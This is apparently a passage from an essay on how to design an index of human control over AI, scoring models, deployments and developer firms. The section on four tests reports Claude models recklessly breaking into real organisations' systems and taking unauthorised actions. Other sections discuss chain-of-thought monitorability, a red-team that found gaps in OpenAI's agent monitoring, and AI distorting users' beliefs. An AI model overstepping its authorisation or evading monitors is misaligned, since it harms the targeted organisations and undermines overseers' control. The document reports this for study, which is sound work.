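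In reply, Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The case for keeping the model level when scoring human control is that some properties stay with the weights wherever anyone uses them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces two such properties to training. Better results from pretraining, the first stage, and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good results, can increase the model's control over what it writes. An agency that buys the finished model can work around these properties, but it can't undo the training that produced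 them.

This matters most for openly released models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it. The developer can also monitor queries and suspend accounts, an advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Training an open model may be the developer's last contribution to human control, and anyone who has the weights may be able to undo that contribution by retraining the model.

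A model's score would measure how hard the model is to control, not whether anyone controls it. It also would not set an upper limit on human control. Michigan's MiCARA, for example, only raises flags, so caseworkers with time to check each case themselves could have full control over the result even if nobody could follow the model's reasoning.

### Which model did the coder rate?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, whose safeguards are more permissive.

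Safeguards can change which model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. According to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), safeguards made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A coder who rates "Fable" therefore has to decide whether that means one set of weights or a product that uses two.

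Results also depend on the test set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. Monitorability varies with settings too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model working at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it would use more computing power. Two coders could therefore score the same model differently if they saw it at different effort settings.

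Since weights and version define a model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 should share one score, and their safeguards should count as part of each deployment. The index should publish a standard test set-up that fixes the tools, the reasoning effort and the safeguards, and report a range where other set-ups give different results. But if the standard set-up had the safeguards off, the score would describe a configuration that most of Anthropic's customers can't use.

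### Fine-tuned copies and short lives

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour). Strictly speaking, each fine-tuned copy is a new model, and a popular open model could have far more copies than an index's coders could score. Scoring only the original would take little work, but the score would sometimes be badly wrong for a copy, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour the score was based on.

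V-Dem splits an empire only where its parts were governed differently, which suggests a compromise for scoring copies of a model. A copy could share the original's score until many people use it or it does clearly worse in a short retest. It would then get its own series of scores, linked to the original's.

Short lifetimes are a problem even without copies. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the first two were its latest Fable model for 84 and 69 days. An index that scored the latest version every 31 December would miss both.

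A model that stayed in use for ten years would not help much to track change, because its weights stay the same. If its score moved, the cause would be new evidence, a new test or different coders. Any real change happens between versions. To measure it, the index has to link versions into a series and have the same coders rate the old and new versions on the same tests. Suppose they score three successive versions at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.61. Separate panels could easily differ by that much just because one is stricter, but a coder who is equally harsh about all three versions doesn't distort the differences between them.

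The scorer must also decide which versions belong in the series. Following a product name is simple, but customers may move to a cheaper model or to another firm's. A series that scores the most capable model on sale each 31 December would suit researchers who want to know where the technology is heading, but it would be a poor guide to the models most people use.

On the scoring sheet, the model's column might look like this:

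| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 if closed, 1 if open | A developer can retrain or withdraw a closed model, but can hold back an open one only before release |
| Boundary | 1 | Coders need a fixed test set-up |
| Persistence | 1 | Only linked versions can show a trend |
| Evidence | 1 | Outside tests concentrate on leading models |
| Differences | Blank | The designer needs trial scores under several set-ups |
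| Shared coders | 2 | The same specialists can rate many models |
| Combination | 0 | Nobody can count how much people use each downloaded copy, so there are no reliable weights |

### Losses that leave the score unchanged

Suppose a benefits agency uses the same model all year, and coders score it at 0.7. In January, the model only raises flags, and caseworkers check every one. In June, the agency lets it reject applications unless a caseworker objects within a day. By December, the agency has halved its staff, checks one rejection in 20, and uses the model for housing and childcare as well. The caseworkers have lost most of their control over who gets help, but the correct score for the model is still 0.7 because the model hasn't changed. The score would also stay the same if 30 other agencies did this and all came to depend on the one model.

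A good score might make this worse. Managers who want to cut back on checking could cite it, even though coders rated the model and not the agency's use of it. A model with full marks for accepting correction will also do what the agency tells it to, which benefits the agency but may leave an applicant with no way to challenge a refusal.

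## Scoring deployments

The benefits agency's model kept its score of 0.7 all year, but a score for the deployment would have fallen in June and again by December, as caseworkers lost control over who got help.

A coder identifies a deployment by its purpose, model, instructions, tools, permissions and supervisors. A series continues when anything other than the purpose changes, because the index is meant to record those changes. A new purpose should start a linked series. When the agency extends the model to housing, for example, different caseworkers may check the results for different applicants, and a single score for both uses could hide poor supervision of one of them.

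*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes autonomy as the result of how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the developer designed the product around it. Tests of the model before release cannot capture all of that, which is a reason to score deployments.

### Who can step in, and when

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system with three layers of oversight. One part of the system transcribes an applicant's words and another evaluates the applicant, so a transcription error may lead to a bad evaluation. The person overseeing the system in real time can ignore the evaluation and make her own. Those who oversee the system as a whole can stop the evaluation module, and compliance staff can stop it and suggest fixes. A coder should rate the layers separately, because stopping the module next month doesn't help an applicant who is being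 evaluated today.

Sometimes the coder would find nobody to name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's national identity system, where no identifiable person had effective responsibility for denying people food.

The timing of human intervention matters most with AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, that thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford, and that people who review only the outputs miss errors. If so, a deployer who can interrupt an agent should score higher than one who only reads its outputs.

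### When approval is a formality

To avoid what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation. Protection is easy to overlook, but without it a caseworker with full authority to overrule the machine may still avoid doing so because her manager counts how many cases she closes.

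Time is the easiest to check, because a coder can often work out how much was available without seeing any logs. A caseworker who has to clear 400 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, for example, has about 67 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving the outputs of military targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

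The rate at which reviewers overrule the machine is harder to interpret. Suppose caseworkers at two agencies each overrule 2 per cent of flags, always correctly, so that both agencies' logs record the same rate. If 2.5 per cent of flags are wrong at the first agency and 20 per cent at the second, caseworkers at the first catch 80 per cent of the wrong flags, while those at the second catch only 10 per cent.

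One way to tell them apart is to send reviewers cases they ought to flag and see whether they do, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes. A benefits agency could mix 40 wrong flags on invented applicants into the ordinary work, along with 40 correct ones. The correct ones are necessary because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every error. If caseworkers reject 30 of the wrong flags and 4 of the correct ones, the result is

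30/40 − 4/40 = 0.65.

Someone who rejects flags at random would score about 0, however often she rejects them. With 40 cases of each kind, the score has a typical error of about 0.08. That is good enough to separate attentive reviewers from inattentive ones, but one round a year would not show a slow decline.

A commenter on the proposal points out that the test will mostly contain the failures its designers expect, and that it ignores institutions that respond slowly to a correctly reported problem or avoid responding for fear of liability. The tester should therefore keep following each invented case after the caseworker objects, to see whether the decision changes. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, much as models do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sensibly recommends putting known-wrong cases into training, but the tester then needs different ones.

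Auditors can avoid the deception by checking a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine. A second person decides each case without seeing the machine's answer. This is slower, and it works only for cases where someone can establish the right answer.

### Four tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A test is also a deployment, with tools, instructions, a purpose and people responsible for it. In these tests, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It was not told which systems were off limits. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released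 products, which is normal in such tests.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. No person took a turn between the model's actions, and Anthropic found the break-ins only in later searches. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A coder who knew nothing about the model could have given these tests a low score for people's ability to step in.

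But the model also mattered. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that reading. It now finds that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The models also differed. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, although it continued in most of Anthropic's re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models.

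Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its checks also suggest that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The same model can therefore be under much better control in one deployment than in another. But fixing the unintended internet access would not have been enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

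Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models were at fault. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### What usage logs can and cannot show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* uses two units of observation. For Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. For other companies' agents, which use Claude through an API, they could see only individual tool calls, which are actions such as running a piece of code.

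In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Experienced users would therefore score lower for control than new users on an index question about how many actions people approve, but higher on one about how often they step in.

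Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, and it advises against rules that require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but the explanation is plausible, since approving hundreds of small steps can become a formality. However, the logs aren't enough to confirm it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The coder should ask whether people can notice a problem and stop it in time, whichever way they supervise.

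The sample from the other companies' agents contained 998,481 tool calls. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none. A person appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of calls for complex goals and 87 per cent for the simplest. The researchers could not group calls into sessions, see whether someone reviewed the work afterwards, or tell real actions from tests.

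Counting calls also gives a different score from counting deployments. If 90 deployments each make 10 calls a day with a person involved, and another 10 each make 1,000 calls a day with nobody involved, then people are involved in 90 per cent of the deployments but only about 8 per cent of the calls. Both figures are correct, but an index that published either one without naming its unit would mislead readers.

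*Who's in Charge?* used AI classifiers on 1.5 million individual conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers checked for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on her values. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent on software development.

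These rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that was always off by one level would also meet that standard. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because users seldom return to report what they did next.

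The study's main limitation for an index is that it could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who gave up slightly more control of her life each week would show up only as a series of unremarkable conversations. She might not complain either, since users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A deployer's satisfaction ratings are therefore poor evidence of control.

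### Coding products from their documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an existing index at this level. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 AI agents as of 31 December 2025. It reports a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four agents act on their own but had no documented way to pause or stop them. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Two of the five agents that operate a web browser offered users no easy way to step in before the task was finished.

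The unit here is the product, which many customers may deploy in different ways. HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set them to run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as the joint work of the platform and the business that uses it, neither of which can fully see the other's part. A coder with only the product's documents would have to guess which setting the customer chose.

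The index also relies on what developers publish. Of its 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. Staufer and colleagues sensibly mark these as "none found", which doesn't mean that a safeguard is absent. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, so it would exclude MiCARA and the tests in which Claude broke into real systems.

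Its division of the coding by question is worth copying. Seven of the researchers did the coding, and each answered certain questions for all 30 products. A strict coder therefore affects every product's answer to a question equally, which achieves much of what V-Dem needs bridge coders for. The drawback is that the answers to each question depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second person reviewed each answer, and the two disagreed on only 37 of 1,350. That rate is weak evidence of how well coders of human control would agree, because most of the questions were factual and the reviewer could see the first answer.

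### How consistently people classify AI systems

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a better test of agreement. For Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken gave 361 people short descriptions of real systems, such as a credit scorer and an iceberg detector. They made 1,831 classifications, each using one of four schemes. Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65 per cent of people chose the same level.

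People agreed more about a system's impact than about its autonomy, which is closer to human control. In the best of the three simpler schemes, they rated impact consistently for five of the eight systems and autonomy consistently for two. The average person matched the experts' answer on autonomy 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three options. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. In the longest scheme, 76 per cent of people rated a tool that predicts drug interactions as having medium autonomy, but the experts had rated it low.

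The respondents were members of the public on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Specialists with access to the deployment should do better. Only 11 US officials answered, too few for Aiken to report their results, and the experts themselves sometimes disagreed. The experiment is more useful as a guide to writing questions. People answered better when given a table summarising the levels, and the scheme with descriptive levels (the system acts, decides or only perceives) did better than one with "high", "medium" and "low". Answers varied more when a description did not mention a specific use. An index should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether a rejection takes effect unless a caseworker objects, rather than ask for a general rating of control.

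### Choosing a sample without a register

Nobody could code every deployment, and there is no complete register to sample from. The European Union's AI Act will fill part of this gap with a database in which suppliers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them, though most private companies that use these systems need not register their use. The Act also requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects checks of this requirement to range from simple checklists to trials that measure whether overseers catch and correct bad outputs. Trials would give coders much better evidence, but they take considerable expertise to run.

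These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Until then, the designer has to assemble a list from government inventories, procurement records, court cases and suppliers' customer lists, and draw a random sample from it. The sample should include a larger share of the deployments that make many decisions or serious ones, and the designer should then weight the results to correct for this. Omissions from the list are the greater danger. Suppose the list covers 60 per cent of deployments, which score 0.6 on average, and the unlisted 40 per cent score 0.4. The true average is 0.52, but even a perfect sample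 from the list would give 0.6. Coding more of the listed deployments would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The index should therefore make no claim about unlisted deployments.

To measure change, it is better to return to the same deployments than to draw new ones. If scores vary between deployments with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the correlation between one year's scores and the next is *r*, the uncertainty of the change in the average of *n* deployments is

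0.25 × √(2(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*).

For 100 deployments with *r* = 0.8, the uncertainty is about 0.016. With a new sample each year, *r* is 0 and the uncertainty is about 0.035. But a fixed sample becomes less representative as old deployments close and new ones, which may have fewer supervisors, never enter it. A designer could replace a fifth of the sample each year, which would also limit how long any deployer can polish its procedures for the coders' next visit.

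The deployment's marks on the scoring sheet reflect these difficulties:

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | A coder can usually name who can overrule or stop the system, and a deployment where nobody can is a finding |
| Boundary | 1 | The index must fix the purpose and say which supervisors count |
| Persistence | 1 | Deployments close or change purpose, so the index needs linked series |
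| Evidence | 1 | Coders need logs or test results that deployers rarely publish |
| Differences | Blank | Offices using the same tool may differ, so the designer needs trial scores |
| Shared coders | 1 | Few people know two deployments well, so much depends on vignettes |
| Combination | 1 | Counts of decisions could serve as weights, but no register shows what is missing |

### Small declines and shared causes

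Scores for individual deployments can miss a loss of control that is small everywhere. Suppose control falls by 0.01 in a year at each of 400 deployments, and each yearly score has a random error of typical size 0.05. The measured change at any one deployment then has an uncertainty of about 0.07, so nobody there would notice the fall. The average change across all 400 has an uncertainty of about 0.0035, nearly three times smaller than the fall. But the fall would be detected only if someone published the average and the errors were independent. Averaging would not help if coders everywhere had grown used to lighter supervision and scored it more generously. Control could also fall without any deployment's score changing, if decisions moved to the less supervised deployments.

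When deployments are scored separately, a common cause is harder to see because each record covers only one deployment. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If a supplier changed one of those models and 30 agencies lost some control in the same month, the index would show 30 local declines, and each agency might blame its own staff. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links that vendor to breaches at three AI companies. Someone who scored each test separately could have missed the connection. Coders should record the model, the supplier and any outside contractor for every deployment, so that analysts can check whether scores fall together in deployments that share any of these.

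Even that would reveal a shared dependence only after something had gone wrong. Each of the 30 agencies might truthfully tell a coder that it could switch off its model tomorrow and hire temporary caseworkers, and each would deserve a good score. But if all 30 had to do so in the same week, there might not be enough caseworkers to hire.

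## Scoring developer firms

When 30 agencies use one model, the firm that trained it can change all 30 deployments with a single update, so the firm is an obvious unit to score. Firms are also convenient to score because each has a legal name, a chief executive, and published policies that coders can compare with what it does. Unlike a model, a firm is also subject to lawsuits from customers and fines from regulators.

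A rater scoring a developer would ask whether its people can direct, correct and stop the AI systems they train, and whether they still decide what the firm builds and releases. Much of the answer depends on what happens inside the firm. AI agents write a large share of the leading developers' code, and an index of products would not cover that work.

### Firms, models or uses

Lawmakers face much the same choice as index designers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Index designers also have good reasons to score developers. How a firm trains a model, who can copy the model's weights and what the firm's own AI agents may do all matter for control before there is a product to regulate. Firms also outlast model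 versions, and most of the staff and working habits behind one version carry over to the next.

Caputo (2025) argues that any approach targeting a few large firms assumes better models come from ever larger pretraining runs, which only those firms can afford and which regulators can track through the computing power they use. Caputo saw growing evidence that this was ceasing to be true. If so, developers nobody had thought to list could build capable models. A handful of large firms still make the strongest models, but the best open models are only some months behind, and anyone can retrain those.

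A firm can also matter a great deal without training the best models. Character.AI relied partly on other companies' models when families sued it over their children's deaths, and a list of frontier developers would probably have left it out.

### Two published ratings

Most published ratings of AI evaluate developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on.

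| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | 13 |
| Indicators | 37, in six domains | 100 |
| Who scores | Seven outside experts | The index's own researchers |
| Evidence | Public documents, and a survey that five firms answered | A report on one flagship model per firm |
| Results | From 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (F) for Mistral, on a scale up to 4.3 | An average of 40 out of 100 |

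In the AI Safety Index, reviewers give every firm a letter grade in each domain they review, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The Institute converts the letters to numbers and averages them, first across reviewers and then across domains. OpenAI came second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01.

As in the AI Agent Index, a strict scorer affects every entry alike, so the ranking within a domain is fairly reliable. Comparisons between domains are less reliable because different reviewers grade different domains. The Future of Life Institute finds that existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very advanced AI, is the weakest domain, but its low scores could be partly due to who graded it.

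Trends are even less reliable, because the panel gained a member for this edition and the Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. If a seventh reviewer marked a full grade below the other six, the average would fall by about 0.14 even if no firm had changed. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, missing the C+ by 0.02. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got worse or the marking got harder, because the individual grades are confidential.

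The Transparency Index has a similar problem. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes the average score of 40 as a significant decline from the year before, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four firms for the first time. Two of those firms, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Without them, the average would have been about 45. Some of the decline may well be real, but showing that would require comparing the same firms on the same indicators.

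The Transparency Index also has a unit of observation smaller than its unit of analysis, because it scores each firm on its flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists these models, such as o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic. Both firms have since released several newer models. Seven firms wrote the reports on their own models, and the index's team wrote the other six. A firm's staff know where to find its disclosures, so part of the gap between two firms' scores could come from who wrote their reports.

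### How much of this is about control?

Only one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index directly measures whether a firm can detect and prevent misbehaviour by its own models in internal use. It is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted those four equally, it would make up 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4 per cent, of the overall grade. A firm that went from an F to an A on it would raise its overall grade by about 0.17 points. Other indicators have much less to do with control. One records whether the firm answered the Institute's survey, and another whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

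The reviewers' comments are more useful here than the grades. They note that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group and that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. They found no defined authority to make such decisions at xAI. The Future of Life Institute adds that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

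Based on these comments, an index of human control could score firms on who can stop a release. A firm would get 0 if it names nobody, 2 if a safety body can object but executives can overrule it, and 4 if a body independent of the executives can stop the release and has shown that it will. This matters because a firm where only the chief executive can stop anything is still under human control, but very few people hold that control.

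A firm's transparency can improve while people's control over its AI stays poor, for example if the firm announces that nobody watches its AI agents at night. The Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. For some firms with no public record on whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation either.

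### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI led the nine firms in risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. On 21 July, two outside researchers arrived to test how well the company monitored its AI agents. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they found gaps, including that the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning training runs when the review began.

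*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. The outside researchers worked on OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff, and the public got a shorter account. Someone scoring OpenAI from its publications alone could easily have missed what they found.

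According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Some changes were already under way during METR's review, which covered only the system as it stood by 21 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, announced more monitoring of chains of thought and better security for research environments.

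A change announced in late October would barely affect a yearly average, so the index should publish OpenAI's scores by date as well. It should label any improvement as based only on the company's statements until someone verifies it.

Reviews like this would not be expensive. If five coders each spent three weeks a year at each of nine firms, the total would be 135 weeks of work, or about three full-time jobs. The obstacle is that firms decide which reviewers to let in and what those reviewers may publish. In another evaluation of OpenAI's work, METR said it had changed no conclusions at the company's request, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

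METR (2026) describes a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which David Rein, one of the two researchers who examined OpenAI, tested part of Anthropic's monitoring. He found weaknesses there too, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Because he has examined two rival developers from the inside, Rein would make an excellent bridge coder if his agreements with both let him rate them.

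### What state laws will let coders see

Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose some of this evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster,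 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The audits could help coders most, since someone other than the developer will have examined the firm. But they could also create a false trend. If the first audits in 2028 reveal problems that had existed for years, several scores could fall at once even though nothing changed that year. To avoid this, coders should be able to revise earlier ratings when new evidence comes out.

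Under the laws, coders can mostly learn whether a firm has a plan and follows it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A firm could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Incident reports in California go to state officials, so coders may never see the details.

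The thresholds also determine which firms must produce documentation. A firm with revenue of $510 million one year and $490 million the next could drop out of the framework requirement just as its finances, and perhaps its safety staff, were shrinking. How to count computing power is also open to argument. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work, such as discarded branches. A developer that spent 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations on abandoned attempts and 0.6 × 10²⁶ on the final model would exceed California's threshold only if the abandoned attempts counted. The EU and California definitions may also diverge over time. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, while SB 53 requires only an annual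 reassessment of its definition.

An index that scored only firms with published safety documents would make the industry look better than it is. Five of the nine firms in the AI Safety Index have published safety frameworks, and their grades average 1.78, compared with 1.27 for all nine. The designer should first choose firms by how capable or widely used their models are, then give any firm that discloses nothing a wide uncertainty range instead of leaving it out.

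### What DeepMind's 88 per cent leaves out

Some firms publish figures that look like ready-made measures of control. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The figure is useful because it describes work inside the firm, and DeepMind could report it every quarter.

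But the figure measures how much the AI needs people, not how much control people have. If next year's model needed help with only half the changes, the figure would drop to 50 per cent even if engineers could still inspect and reject every change. The AI's need for people does matter for a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems serve people partly because the systems can't run without them. An index could include the figure, labelled as dependence on human work.

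The figure also counts a one-line instruction the same as a careful rewrite, and it doesn't reflect volume. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 code changes a month, with people involved in 95 per cent of them, and a year later makes 50,000, with people involved in 88 per cent. The share has fallen only slightly, but changes without any human involvement have risen from 500 to 6,000. If the firm has hired nobody, each change that involves a person now gets about a fifth as much attention as before. The figure also leaves out decisions made outside the code, such as which experiments to run or when a model is ready for release.

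DeepMind's own accounts show why a report shouldn't rely heavily on one number. In October, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, since AI can help a great deal without making progress faster than before. But coders who each read only one of them could reach quite different conclusions about who does the work.

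### Few firms and fewer independent coders

Scoring nine firms with five coders each would require only 45 coder assignments, and one specialist can rate all nine firms. Finding specialists with no stake in the result is harder. Wan and colleagues disclose that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google, one of the firms they scored, in October 2025. By then he had stopped working on the index and all the scores were final. A colleague also reviewed his contributions. This is a sensible way to handle such conflicts of interest, which will keep arising because AI developers want to hire the people who understand them well.

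Outside testers also have ties to the firms. The Future of Life Institute now asks firms about their financial and governance links to evaluators, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer compensation for external testing. A coder can also have a public position against the firms. One of the Institute's seven reviewers founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. This is no reason to distrust her grades, but an AI index's rules on coders' ties should cover campaigners as well as employees.

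The Institute names its reviewers but doesn't publish their grades. V-Dem publishes its coders' ratings without naming them, which lets outsiders check the results. But in a field this small, a firm might guess which anonymous coder gave it a low score. An index could reduce this risk by publishing ratings only for questions that many coders answered. It should bar coders from rating a recent employer or client, and recalculate every firm's score without the coders who have declared a tie to a firm. If a score changes by more than its uncertainty, the index should publish both versions.

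A regulator could give coders better access. Lawfare reports that the US government is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The body's staff might see what METR needed an invitation to see. But critics often say that industry captures such bodies, and capture would bias the body's ratings.

A designer might mark the developer firm like this:

| Test | Mark | Reason |
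|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | A coder can name executives who can stop a training run or withdraw a service |
| Boundary | 1 | The index must say whether parent companies, customers' uses and downloaded copies count |
| Persistence | 2 | The leading developers have outlived many of their models |
| Evidence | 1 | Coders depend on firms' disclosures until audits or inside reviews become routine |
| Differences | Blank | One firm's products may vary widely, so the designer needs trial scores for several of them |
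| Shared coders | 2 | The same specialists can rate every firm |
| Combination | 1 | Use could serve as a weight, but deployers' scores may count the same decisions |

### What happens outside the firm

A developer may know little about what its customers do. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was pressed on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. A coder scoring Anthropic would know no more than he did. Only a score for the deployment would show whether that human had 20 seconds or an hour to decide.

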